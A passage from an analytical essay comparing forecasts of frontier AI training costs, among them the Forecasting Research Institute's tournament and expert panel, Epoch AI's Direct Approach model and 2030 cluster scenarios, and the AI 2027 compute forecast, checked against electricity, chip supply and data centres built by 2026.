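The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The forecasters therefore could not have taken into account ChatGPT, GPT-4, which OpenAI announced the following March, or Epoch AI's first study of spending growth, which also came out in 2023. Machine-learning researchers, like the forecasters, were surprised by the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023, as Piper describes in *Language models surprised us*.

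They did have some useful evidence in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, published earlier in 2022, which had found that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At least one team knew of this work, because it mentioned the trend found by Sevilla and colleagues in its rationale on a different question, which Hadshar quotes. With hardware improving about 1.4-fold a year, fourfold growth in compute means spending grows about 2.9-fold a year. Starting from the $10 million that teams took to be the current cost, this gives about $100 million by the end of 2024. That forecast would have been too low by a factor of four instead of 11.

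The forecasters could also have allowed for training runs they did not know about. Hadshar notes that they did not highlight this possibility, even though the question counted unreleased models, and that they may have missed it or misunderstood the rules. GPT-4 was still unreleased in October 2022. Cotra had guessed in 2020 that the largest secret run was two to eight times as expensive as the largest published one. Multiplying $10 million by that range would have given a current cost of $20 million to $80 million, which includes the later estimates for GPT-4.

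The forecasters did not know about ChatGPT and GPT-4, which partly excuses the error in their 2024 forecast but is a much weaker excuse for their long-run growth rate. Their long-run forecast of under 9% growth a year departed from every published measurement of the trend, and the arguments for such a departure were mostly about the next few years.

### The tournament's record on other questions

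The forecasters missed on other AI questions too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions once the outcomes were known. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

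General scepticism about technology does not explain this, because the same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50.

The scoring also supports the simple calculation above. Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The whole group's median forecasts were more accurate than individual forecasts but did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favour simple rules. Training cost changes quickly, so a no-change rule would have done very badly on it, and the result of extrapolation would have depended heavily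 on the trend chosen.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk. The tournament therefore gives little reason to trust the group's 2050 spending forecasts based on its general skill, especially since its 2024 forecasts on the same question were so far off.

### The 2025 expert panel

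In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, company leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. The panel's median expert expected private investment in AI to grow 12% a year, from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030.

The starting value of $130 billion is lower than the $151 billion Stanford HAI reports for 2024, almost certainly because it is adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose about 16% between 2021 and 2024, and $151 billion divided by 1.16 is $130 billion. The question therefore appears to use Stanford HAI's series in 2021 dollars, so the panel's forecast of $260 billion should be in 2021 dollars too.

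Private investment reached $345 billion in 2025, or about $290 billion in 2021 dollars, after growing about 2.2-fold in real terms in one year. This already exceeded the median forecast for 2030.

The forecast could still be right, because it is about the level in 2030. Private investment fell by more than a quarter between 2021 and 2023 and could fall again. It could fall even if the industry is healthy, because Anthropic has filed to go public and OpenAI is preparing to. Money they raise on the stock market would not count as private investment, even if they spent all of it on chips, so a correct forecast of private investment would reveal little about the cost of training runs.

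The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the total capacity of the world's data centres of at least 100 megawatts to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Superforecasters expected 86 gigawatts and members of the public 83. The experts' figure implies growth of 17% a year and is within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts.

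Given current investment plans, 92 gigawatts looks low. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion a gigawatt, the additional 56 gigawatts would cost about $2.1 trillion. The nine largest cloud companies are on course to invest more than $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2027. Some of that money will go on warehouses, replacement chips and smaller sites, and electricity shortages could delay construction. But if about three-quarters of the investment paid for new large AI data centres, those three years of spending would cover the increase that the panel expected over six years.

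In the same survey, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so the score was a noisy measure, but the question's rules already guaranteed a result of at least 33%. However, a quarter of the panel's superforecasters had expected 60% or more by 2030.

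## Epoch's 2023 Direct Approach model

Epoch AI published its model about half a year after the tournament's forecasters finished. In the model, spending keeps growing fast until it nears a set share of the world economy and then grows only as fast as the economy, whereas the forecasters expected slow growth from the start. In a central case of the model, the largest training run in 2050 costs about $330 billion, more than a thousand times the superforecasters' median forecast.

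### What the model is for

Epoch AI built the Direct Approach model to estimate when someone will be able to train TAI, which it defines as AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution if widely used. Epoch AI first estimates how much compute the training would take by extrapolating a scaling law, an equation for how a language model's errors shrink as it gets more parameters and more training text. The target is the point at which human judges could no longer tell the model's scientific writing from a scientist's over roughly the length of a paper. In a plain-language guide to the method, the research group Convergence Analysis points out the crucial assumption that a model whose work looks the same as a human's is equally competent. The approach is "direct" because it starts from the measured performance of AI models, while Cotra started from brains and evolution.

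The second step, as in Cotra's forecast, is to project how much compute developers can afford. Epoch AI counts better algorithms as extra compute, where Cotra had them lower the requirement:

effective compute = spending on the largest run × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different random inputs. Its estimate of the probability of TAI by a given year is the share of runs that have passed the requirement by then.

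Epoch AI describes the model as "fundamentally extrapolative" and warns that its output is not the authors' overall view of when TAI will arrive. The same warning applies to the spending path, which assumes that past trends continue up to a limit. The model does not include profits, investors or competition, which would help explain why anyone spends the money.

### The investment inputs

Four inputs determine the spending path. Epoch AI gives 80% intervals, so it expects the true value to fall outside them one time in five.

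| Input | Value | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run in 2023 | about $60 million | single value |
| Growth of spending before the ceiling takes effect | 34–91% a year, revised in October 2023 to 146–246% | normal (bell curve) |
| World output | $117 trillion in 2023, growing 0.4–4.75% a year | normal |
| Ceiling on one run, as a share of world output | 0.0137–1.46% | lognormal (bell curve on a logarithmic scale) |

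Each simulated run draws one growth rate for spending, one for world output and one ceiling on spending, and keeps them for the whole period. In a run that draws 90% for spending growth, spending grows 90% a year for decades unless it reaches the ceiling.

The model's starting value is a tentative estimate of GPT-4's training cost, updated to 2023 using past growth. Epoch AI's description gives $61 million and the appendix with the equations gives $60 million, a negligible difference. The figures for world output growth differ slightly more. Epoch AI took 1.9% a year from an OECD projection and called it the centre of its interval of 0.4% to 4.75%, but the midpoint of that interval is 2.58%, which the appendix uses.

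The spending ceiling is the least certain input. Epoch AI described its range, $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023 dollars, as tentative and gave no derivation, whereas Cotra had at least compared hers with the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The distribution has no upper limit, so in about 1 of every 6,500 simulated runs, developers could spend more than the world's entire output on training one model. Such runs hardly affect the results, but they show that the ceiling is a statistical guess and not an estimate of what anyone could raise.

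### How the ceiling slows growth

Spending could rise at its full rate until it hit the ceiling and then stop abruptly. Epoch AI used a formula that makes the change gradual:

I = l × (1 − exp(−v/l))

- I is the modelled spending on the largest training run in a given year.
- v is what spending would be that year if it had kept growing at its original rate with no ceiling.
- l is the ceiling in dollars, found by multiplying world output by the largest share of it that one run may cost.
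- exp is the exponential function, so exp(−v/l) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −v/l.

When uncapped spending, v, is small compared with the ceiling, l, the formula gives almost exactly v. If v is a tenth of l, modelled spending is 95% of v. When v equals l, modelled spending is 63% of l, and when v is three times l, it is 95% of l. Modelled spending never reaches the ceiling, but after v has grown for a few more years, the gap is too small to matter.

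The ceiling rises each year with world output. Once v is far above l, modelled spending therefore grows at the same rate as the world economy, which is between 0.4% and 4.75% a year in most simulated runs.

### A central case to 2050

The median ceiling is 0.14% of world output, or $165 billion in 2023. In the table below, spending starts at $60 million in 2023 and is capped at that share of world output, which grows 2.58% a year. On one path, spending grows 63% a year, the middle of the original range. On the other, it triples every year, close to the middle of the revised range.

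| Year | Ceiling | Spending, growing 63% a year at first | Spending, tripling each year at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $165 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| 2025 | $173 billion | $160 million | $540 million |
| 2030 | $197 billion | $1.8 billion | $96 billion |
| 2035 | $224 billion | $20 billion | $224 billion |
| 2040 | $254 billion | $156 billion | $254 billion |
| 2045 | $289 billion | $289 billion | $289 billion |
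| 2050 | $328 billion | $328 billion | $328 billion |

Without a ceiling, spending would pass $165 billion in 2030 if it tripled every year, or in 2039 if it grew 63% a year. Spending on the faster path is more than 50 times that on the slower one in 2030, but the ceiling makes them equal by 2045.

Spending growth slows fairly sharply on both paths. On the slower path, spending rises 40% in 2040, 30% in 2041, 20% in 2042, 10% in 2043 and less than 5% in 2044. On the faster path, it more than doubles in 2030, rises about 80% in 2031 and reaches the ceiling by the end of 2032.

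Spending grows about 5,500-fold from 2023 to 2050 on either path, an average of roughly 37% a year. Growth stays well above that rate for about 15 years on one path and about eight on the other, then slows to the pace of the world economy on both.

The early growth rate determines when spending reaches the ceiling, while the starting value and the ceiling determine average growth to 2050. With the ceiling at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, average growth falls to 26% a year and the largest training run of 2050 costs $32 billion. With the ceiling at the top, average growth is 50% a year and the largest run costs $3.4 trillion. Raising the starting value tenfold, to $600 million, lowers average growth to 26% a year because spending starts closer to the ceiling.

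Slow growth is an exception. If uncapped growth is 34% a year, the low end of the original range, spending reaches only $128 billion by 2050, and its growth averages 33% a year. With the median ceiling, spending comes within 5% of the ceiling by 2050 only if uncapped growth is at least 43% a year. Every rate in the revised range is higher than that.

Average growth rates can also mislead when two forecasts start from different amounts. Cotra's path averages 29% a year from 2025, lower than the 37% here, but it ends much higher than this one, at $549 billion, because she started from $1 billion and allowed a higher ceiling.

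The early growth rate of spending greatly affects the forecast date of TAI, though, because spending that reaches $100 billion ten years sooner can pay for TAI ten years sooner. When Hadshar replaced Epoch AI's original inputs with the tournament's forecasts, spending growth accounted for more of the change in the model's results than any other input.

### The revision of October 2023

Epoch AI first published the model with a growth range of 34–91% a year (a multiplier of 1.3–1.9). On 20 October 2023 it raised the range to 146–246% (a multiplier of 2.5–3.5).

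Epoch AI based the original range on the trend among the very largest training runs in its 2023 cost study, and the new range on the trend among all significant runs in the same data. It wrote that it now considered the broader trend a sounder basis. Some of the published description still reflects the first choice. It gives past growth in spending on large-scale runs as 25.9–151.3% a year from 2015 to 2022 but assumes future growth of 146–246%, so nearly all of the assumed range is above the historical range.

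Epoch AI never updated the appendix either. Its equations draw spending growth from a normal distribution with a mean of 62.7% and a standard deviation of 22.3 percentage points, which gives the old interval of 34–91%. Rebuilding the model from those equations gives the slower path in the table, with spending under $2 billion in 2030, while Epoch AI's current inputs put it near $100 billion. Epoch AI switched off the interactive version in March 2024, which makes the mistake easier to miss. Analyses from before the revision, including Hadshar's comparison with the tournament, also use the old range.

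Epoch AI's stated reason for the change is not entirely convincing. The model concerns the most expensive run in the world, but a trend among all significant runs includes many small projects that were catching up. Changing the sample removed the distortion that the early Go-playing programs had caused in the slower rate, but the new rate measures something other than growth at the frontier.

### The starting value and GPT-4

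Epoch AI's estimate of $60 million has held up well, as it is halfway between two figures for the cost of GPT-4's final run. Cottier and colleagues later put the amortized cost at $40 million, and at rental prices the run would have cost about $80 million.

The $60 million figure also implies an amount of compute close to Epoch AI's later estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI assumed that a dollar bought 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2023, so $60 million would buy 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its later estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The accuracy of the compute figure matters more to the model than that of the dollar figure, because an error in cost can be offset by an opposite error in FLOP per dollar.

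Sam Altman's figure of more than $100 million is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's $40 million. A reader who commented on Epoch's announcement of its trends dashboard presented Altman's figure as a correction, but the two conflict only if Altman meant the final training run alone.

Starting from $40 million or $100 million makes little difference to the path to 2050. Average growth in the central case is 40% a year from the lower figure and 35% from the higher one. Starting from the $800 million purchase price of GPT-4's cluster would lower the average further, to 25%, but that would be the wrong measure. Epoch AI spreads the price of a chip over its working life, so the starting value is the cost of using the hardware for one run.

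### The growth ranges since 2023

The table gives a first test of the two growth ranges. It applies each range to the $60 million starting value and compares the results with the cost of the most expensive known training run in each year since 2023. The ceiling has almost no effect this early.

| Year | Original range | Revised range | Most expensive known run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $80–115 million | $150–210 million | GPT-4.5, about $390 million |
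| 2025 | $110–220 million | $360–720 million | Grok 4, about $490 million |
| 2026 | $140–420 million | $890 million–$2.5 billion | No estimate |

The original range was much too low. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is more than twice the top of the range for 2025 and is also above the top of the range for 2026. The revised range was too low for 2024, but for 2025 it contains the Grok 4 estimate, which is slightly below the range's centre of about $530 million.

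The result for 2024 depends on dating GPT-4.5 by its training rather than by its release the next year. Among models released in 2024, the most expensive in Epoch AI's table is Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at $50 million. The record cost grew by only 18% a year between GPT-4's release and Llama's, so in the summer of 2024 even the original range could have looked too high. A year later, Grok 4 cost ten times as much as Llama. With jumps this large, two or three years of data are little help in determining whether growth is 150% or 250% a year, though they are enough to rule out 63%.

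The growth rate from GPT-4 to Grok 4 also depends on how GPT-4 is priced. Amortized cost rose from $40 million to $500 million in 2.3 years, or 197% a year, which is almost exactly the middle of the revised range. At rental prices, the cost rose from about $80 million to $490 million, or 119% a year, which falls between the original and revised ranges. Rental prices are probably the fairer measure of growth in the size of the effort, because the age of GPT-4's chips lowers its amortized cost. By that measure, the revised range is somewhat too high, though closer than the original.

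The longer trends are also close to the revised range and far above 91%. Cottier and colleagues estimate growth of 140% a year since 2016, just under the range, and Epoch AI's current dashboard gives 250%, just over it. The revision therefore improved the forecast of frontier spending, even though the evidence for it came from a sample that was not limited to frontier models.

### The ceiling is still untested

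Past spending provides almost no evidence about the ceiling, because no training run has come near it. Grok 4's final run cost about 0.0004% of world output, and a run at the median ceiling would take roughly 340 times that share. Restarting the central case from Grok 4's $490 million in 2025 gives average growth of 30% a year to 2050, but that figure depends almost entirely on the ceiling.

The 0.14% ceiling is probably harder to reach than it sounds. Epoch AI assumed that a chip lasts about three years when hardware improves by 30% a year. A 90-day run uses up about a twelfth of that life, so a run costing $165 billion would need about $2 trillion worth of chips. That is two years of the world's capital expenditure on AI at the current pace, which Epoch AI puts at almost $1 trillion a year. A longer run would need fewer chips, and buyers could spread the purchases over several years, but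 the chips would also have to be in one place or closely linked.

The ceiling also covers only the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If that share stayed the same, a developer training a model at the median ceiling would spend 1.4% of world output on research compute, and one at the top of Epoch AI's range would spend nearly 15%. Developers would presumably cut back on experiments long before that, or devote more of their budgets to the final run. Still, the upper part of the range looks hard to reach unless AI already brings in enormous revenue or the economy is growing much faster than it is now.

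The model leaves out the faster economic growth that TAI would be expected to bring. In every simulated run, world output grows at a modest rate that doesn't depend on what AI can do. This is reasonable for estimating the year in which TAI becomes affordable, but it makes the spending path less useful after that year, when a larger economy would raise the ceiling on spending. With the revised inputs, the model's median date for TAI is 2029, so in more than half of the simulated runs, TAI is already possible for most of the path to 2050 but has no effect on economic growth.

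The low end of the ceiling can be tested much sooner. If the cost of the largest training run keeps growing 2.4 to 3.5 times a year from Grok 4's, it will pass 0.0137% of world output, by then about $18 billion, between 2028 and 2030.

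## Scenarios from 2025 for the largest training cluster

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives three scenarios for the cost of the most expensive training cluster in 2030: $30 billion (conservative), $200 billion (median) and $1 trillion (aggressive). Cotra and the Direct Approach model forecast the cost of a single training run, which is much smaller than the cost of a cluster, so comparing their forecasts with these scenarios requires a conversion.

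| Scenario | Cluster cost in 2030 | Growth per year to 2030 | Growth per year after 2030 | Amortized hardware cost of one run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 1.6 times | None | $5 billion |
| Median | $200 billion | 2.3 times | 20% | $32 billion |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 3.2 times | 30% | $160 billion |

The growth rates up to 2030 follow from a starting value of about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025, roughly the price of the largest clusters at the time. The last column applies the depreciation formula given earlier to new chips and a six-month run, and excludes electricity. On that basis, the conservative scenario is close to Cotra's path, which reaches $4–5.7 billion in 2030. The median scenario falls between the Direct Approach model's two paths, $1.8 billion and $96 billion.

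### The reasons behind each scenario

The conservative scenario assumes that AI progress disappoints investors within two years. Companies finish the clusters they are already building, each costing around $10 billion or somewhat more, and then build no larger ones. Even in this case, Epoch AI expected a plateau rather than a decline, because training compute had grown steadily for 15 years and companies had already planned more.

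In the median scenario, investment keeps growing at its past rate until 2030, supported by revenue that grows at a similar pace. Limited supplies of electricity and chips then slow investment growth to 20% a year.

The aggressive scenario requires investors to believe that AI will soon automate much of the economy and earn trillions of dollars within a decade. It also requires developers to build faster than usual by avoiding the normal permit process. Epoch AI cites a US executive order that opened federal land to AI infrastructure as a precedent. After 2030, electricity limits growth to 30% a year.

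Epoch AI also polled 13 of its staff on 24 March 2025. Each estimated the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles for investment in the largest training run of 2028, and Epoch AI chose scenarios that roughly matched the average answers. The poll adds little independent evidence, since the staff worked with the same data used to build the scenarios.

Epoch AI considers the projections less reliable after 2030. By 2050 the largest cluster would cost $7.7 trillion in the median scenario and $190 trillion in the aggressive one, about one and a half times current annual world output. Growth in the median scenario averages 37% a year from 2025 to 2050, the same as in the central case of the Direct Approach model. Growth in the conservative scenario averages just under 10%, close to the superforecasters' 8.6%, but the scenario starts from a far larger sum than theirs.

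### How spending turns into compute

The compute in a training run depends on the size of the cluster and how long it runs:

training compute = cluster cost × FLOP per second per dollar × seconds of training

The growth rates of the three factors therefore multiply. Epoch AI assumes that price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year, because chips become about 1.4 times as fast each year while their prices rise by up to 20%. It also assumes that the longest runs, which took about 100 days in 2025, become 13% longer each year. This rate is a compromise between no growth, if competition forces developers to release models quickly, and growth of 31% a year up to a limit of about nine months.

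Training compute had been growing 4.6-fold a year. To continue that trend, spending on clusters has to grow about 3.1-fold a year:

3.1 × 1.3 × 1.13 = 4.6

Epoch AI derived the 3.1-fold annual growth in spending by dividing the growth of compute by the other two rates, so that the median scenario would continue the compute trend. But the scenario's $200 billion cluster implies a slowdown. Spending that grows 3.1-fold a year from $3 billion would reach almost $900 billion by the start of 2030. Reaching $200 billion takes only 2.3-fold growth a year, at which compute grows 3.4-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. Over five years, that multiplies compute by about 450 instead of about 2,000. The aggressive scenario does keep compute on its trend.

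As a forecast of spending, $200 billion still fits the record better than $900 billion. In a survey of more than 500 AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the hardware cost of the leading ones doubled every year. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report by Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, says the hardware price of the largest clusters grew 1.9 times a year. Cottier and colleagues found growth of 2.5 times a year. All three rates are well below 3.1 times a year, probably because the switch to less precise number formats also added compute.

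An earlier extrapolation by Epoch AI put the hardware cost of training the most expensive model at $140 billion by 2030, according to *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) in Fortune. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, explained that compute was growing fourfold a year and efficiency 1.3-fold, so costs roughly tripled each year. He called the result "a naive extrapolation based on historical data".

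The $140 billion is slightly below the median scenario, but it may be the cost of a single training run rather than of a cluster. A cost that triples every year and reaches $140 billion in 2030 would have been about $200 million in 2024. That was plausible for one training run, whereas the largest clusters of 2024 cost billions. If the $140 billion is for a run, the cluster used for it would cost close to $900 billion, which is again near the aggressive scenario.

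### The check on total electricity demand

Epoch AI's first drafts of the scenarios had higher figures, $300 billion in the median case and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. It lowered both after working out how much electricity they would require.

The scenarios set the cost of only the largest run, but other developers train large models too. In the median scenario, all the models trained in a year together need about five times as much compute as the largest one. Epoch AI added up this compute, calculated how many of the best available chips would supply it running all year, and multiplied that number by the power each chip needs. It then compared the totals with the capacity of the world's AI data centres, about 11 gigawatts (GW) in 2024 and on the order of 100 GW by 2030.

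Even the lowered median scenario requires around 50 GW for training in 2030. That would take half of all AI capacity and leave the rest for research and serving users, which Epoch AI considered feasible. The aggressive scenario requires 700 GW, seven times the expected supply, and up to $13 trillion of hardware. Epoch AI called this "plausible but unlikely". It noted that the highest forecast of AI power demand in a report by the research organisation RAND was also about 700 GW, but elsewhere Epoch AI gives the range of RAND's forecasts as 45 to 327 GW.

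Most of the 700 GW comes from clusters other than the largest, because the aggressive scenario also assumes that more than 50 models in 2030 come within a factor of ten of the largest run. At the same ratio of power to hardware cost, a single $1 trillion cluster would draw about 54 GW. If one company built such a cluster and its competitors fell behind, the power needed would be far below 700 GW, although 54 GW for one training run is still extreme.

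### Electricity as a limit

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would lead to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Supply available by 2030 | Largest possible run |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
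| Electricity across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or their equivalent) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays as signals pass between chips | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was probably possible, and that electricity would become scarce first, followed by chips.

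Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run by scaling up from Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing a total of 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or nearly 6 GW.

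The assumption about longer runs matters a lot. If runs stay as short as Llama's 72 days, the same calculation gives 17 GW. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published a year later, cites reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months and says their length might stop growing. It puts the power demand of the largest run at about 10 GW and the cost of its cluster at $200 billion, the same as the median scenario. A separate Epoch AI forecast with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, gives a range of 4 to 16 GW.

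Most of these figures exceed the 5 GW judged possible at one campus in the 2024 study, so a developer would have to divide a run among several sites. This is technically feasible because training already proceeds in batches. Each site would process part of each batch, and the sites would exchange results before starting the next. Epoch AI calculated that even sites spread across the United States could exchange results in about a tenth of a second, given enough bandwidth, which allows about 240 million updates in a 300-day run. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre.

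The power one developer could gather this way depends on competition for it. In Epoch AI's central estimate, the capacity of all US data centres grows 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest AI company controls a third of that and commits 80% of its share to one run, the run gets 8 GW. That would be enough for the 6 GW run but not for a 10 GW one.

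Money is a smaller obstacle to powering the cluster than time. New power lines and grid connections take years, however much a company is willing to pay. Epoch AI estimated that building gas plants and buying their electricity would add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030.

### Evidence on electricity from 2026

Data centres have kept up with these projections so far. Colossus 2, the largest, has 1.246 gigawatts (GW) of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, the largest site would have more than 4 GW by May 2028. But the largest site Epoch AI expects by then, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, would have 2.26 GW, so single sites are likely to fall behind the trend unless a company expands its plans soon.

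The total supply looks better. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 GW. According to its *AI data centers*, the 86 sites it tracked in September held about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the current sites have a similar share of the world's AI power capacity, the total is roughly 36 GW and would need to grow by about 40% a year to reach 100 GW by the start of 2030. Construction is on a comparable scale. Arnold (2026), an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, reports that builders were working on more than 23 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of September 2025, three-quarters of it in the United States. Some of this capacity is for uses other than AI.

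Announcements are a much less reliable guide to future capacity than construction. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts, and that half of those will reach their planned capacity. Only about a quarter of the planned power would then be in use. Local opposition and power shortages have not yet discouraged new proposals. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts 84 in the first half of the year.

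### Chip production as a limit

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. If one company can get at most a fifth of the supply, manufacturers would have to produce about 100 million. Epoch AI's median estimate was that they could supply that many for training alone.

Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the production of AI processors. Packaging joins a processor and its memory into one unit, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates it. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory stacked beside the processor. Epoch AI expected the number of AI processors to grow by 30–100% a year, in line with the planned expansion of packaging and memory production. According to Epoch AI, packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025.

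Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor manufacturing. AI companies can therefore still get more processors by outbidding phone and computer makers. They already buy nearly all the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so getting much more of either depends on new production lines.

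So far chip manufacturers have expanded quickly enough. Customers had received about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), fewer than the 2030 run alone would need. But *AI in 2030* projects that the world's installed capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year, to more than 400 million by the start of 2030, and the run would then use under 5% of the total. The computing capacity of new chips sold has been growing slightly faster than this projected rate, at about 2.5 times a year. This supports Epoch AI's view that electricity will limit the largest runs before chips do.

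### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Chip supply is also the starting point of a forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within three years. The forecast follows the spending of one leading company, which Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, modelled on OpenAI. It stops at the end of 2027, so it says nothing directly about 2030, but it can already be compared with two years of OpenAI's results and plans:

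| Year | Forecast compute cost | OpenAI's compute cost | Forecast revenue | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion | $14 billion | $13 billion |
| 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned | $45 billion | No figure |
| 2027 | $100 billion | | $140 billion | |

Dean estimates growth in spending from the supply of chips. Chips become 1.35 times more efficient each year, and packaging and memory limit growth in chip production to 1.65-fold a year, so the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 2.25-fold a year. The leading company's share of that stock grows 1.5-fold a year, from about 5% to as much as 20%, so its computing power grows 3.4-fold a year. Because each dollar buys 1.4 to 1.5 times as much computing power every year, spending grows about 2.4-fold a year.

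In the forecast, revenue rises from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, while compute cost rises from $6 billion to $100 billion, or 2.6-fold a year. The summary describes both as growing "around 3x/year", which is right for revenue but rounds up the growth in cost. A more detailed breakdown in the same forecast puts the 2027 compute cost at $120 billion, which is closer to tripling each year.

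The forecast for 2025 was very accurate, though Dean made it when a quarter of the year had passed. OpenAI plans to spend a quarter more in 2026 than the forecast. The supply forecast was a little too high. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and customers had received roughly 15 million by November.

The forecast is less convincing about training. Dean assumed that OpenAI used 40% of its compute for training runs in 2024, three-fifths of that for pre-training the next generation of models, and 4% for research experiments. But GPT-4.5's final run accounted for only about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending that year. Training the scenario's model for early 2026 takes 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times as much as Grok 4. Dean describes the division of compute among uses as "a best guess not an informed forecast". The company's total spending can therefore match the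 forecast while its largest training run costs much less than the scenario implies.

By the end of 2027, the leading company in the scenario uses 10 GW, as much as *AI in 2030* assigns to the largest single run more than two years later. Dean expects growth in chip production to slow to about 1.25 times a year after 2027, because AI chips will take up so much of TSMC's advanced manufacturing. Investment slows similarly in Epoch AI's median scenario, but only from 2030.

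### Clusters built and announced by late 2026

Actual sites can be compared with Epoch AI's scenarios using estimates of their power. According to Epoch AI, a typical AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The table applies the $30 billion figure to the largest present site and to two later records from Epoch AI's list. The last two columns show what the largest cluster would cost on each date if its cost grew at a constant rate from $3 billion to the scenario's 2030 value.

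| Site and date | Server power | Hardware cost | Median path | Aggressive path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.25 GW | $37 billion | $15 billion | $27 billion |
| Colossus 2, February 2027 | 1.53 GW | $46 billion | $18 billion | $36 billion |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, May 2028 | 2.26 GW | $68 billion | $51 billion | $150 billion |

The conservative scenario no longer fits, because the hardware at one site already costs more than the $30 billion at which that scenario levels off, and companies are building larger sites. Colossus 2 is ahead of the aggressive path for now. But the scenarios describe hardware that a developer uses for one training run, and three companies share Colossus 2. A third of the site would be worth about $12 billion, slightly below the median path.

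By 2028 the largest known site is well below the aggressive path and only a third above the median one. A $1 trillion cluster would need almost 15 times the hardware of Fairwater Wisconsin, and nobody has started building anything close to that. Even in the median scenario, the cost of the largest cluster has to triple in the 20 months after Fairwater Wisconsin is due to open.

No single site on Epoch AI's list would be large enough for that, but a group of sites might be. By May 2026, OpenAI's Stargate programme had about 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of estimated investment (Quartz, 2026). At $30 billion a gigawatt, its hardware would cost about $210 billion, almost exactly the median scenario's figure. But OpenAI would have to connect most of those sites for one run and stop using them to serve customers until it finished.

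The clusters that companies have built or announced are therefore closest to the median scenario, and they are more likely to end up below it than above. Delays could push them lower still. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft to finish Fairwater by September 2027, but a year later its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts completion in the second quarter of 2028.

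## Forecasts of a slowdown around 2030

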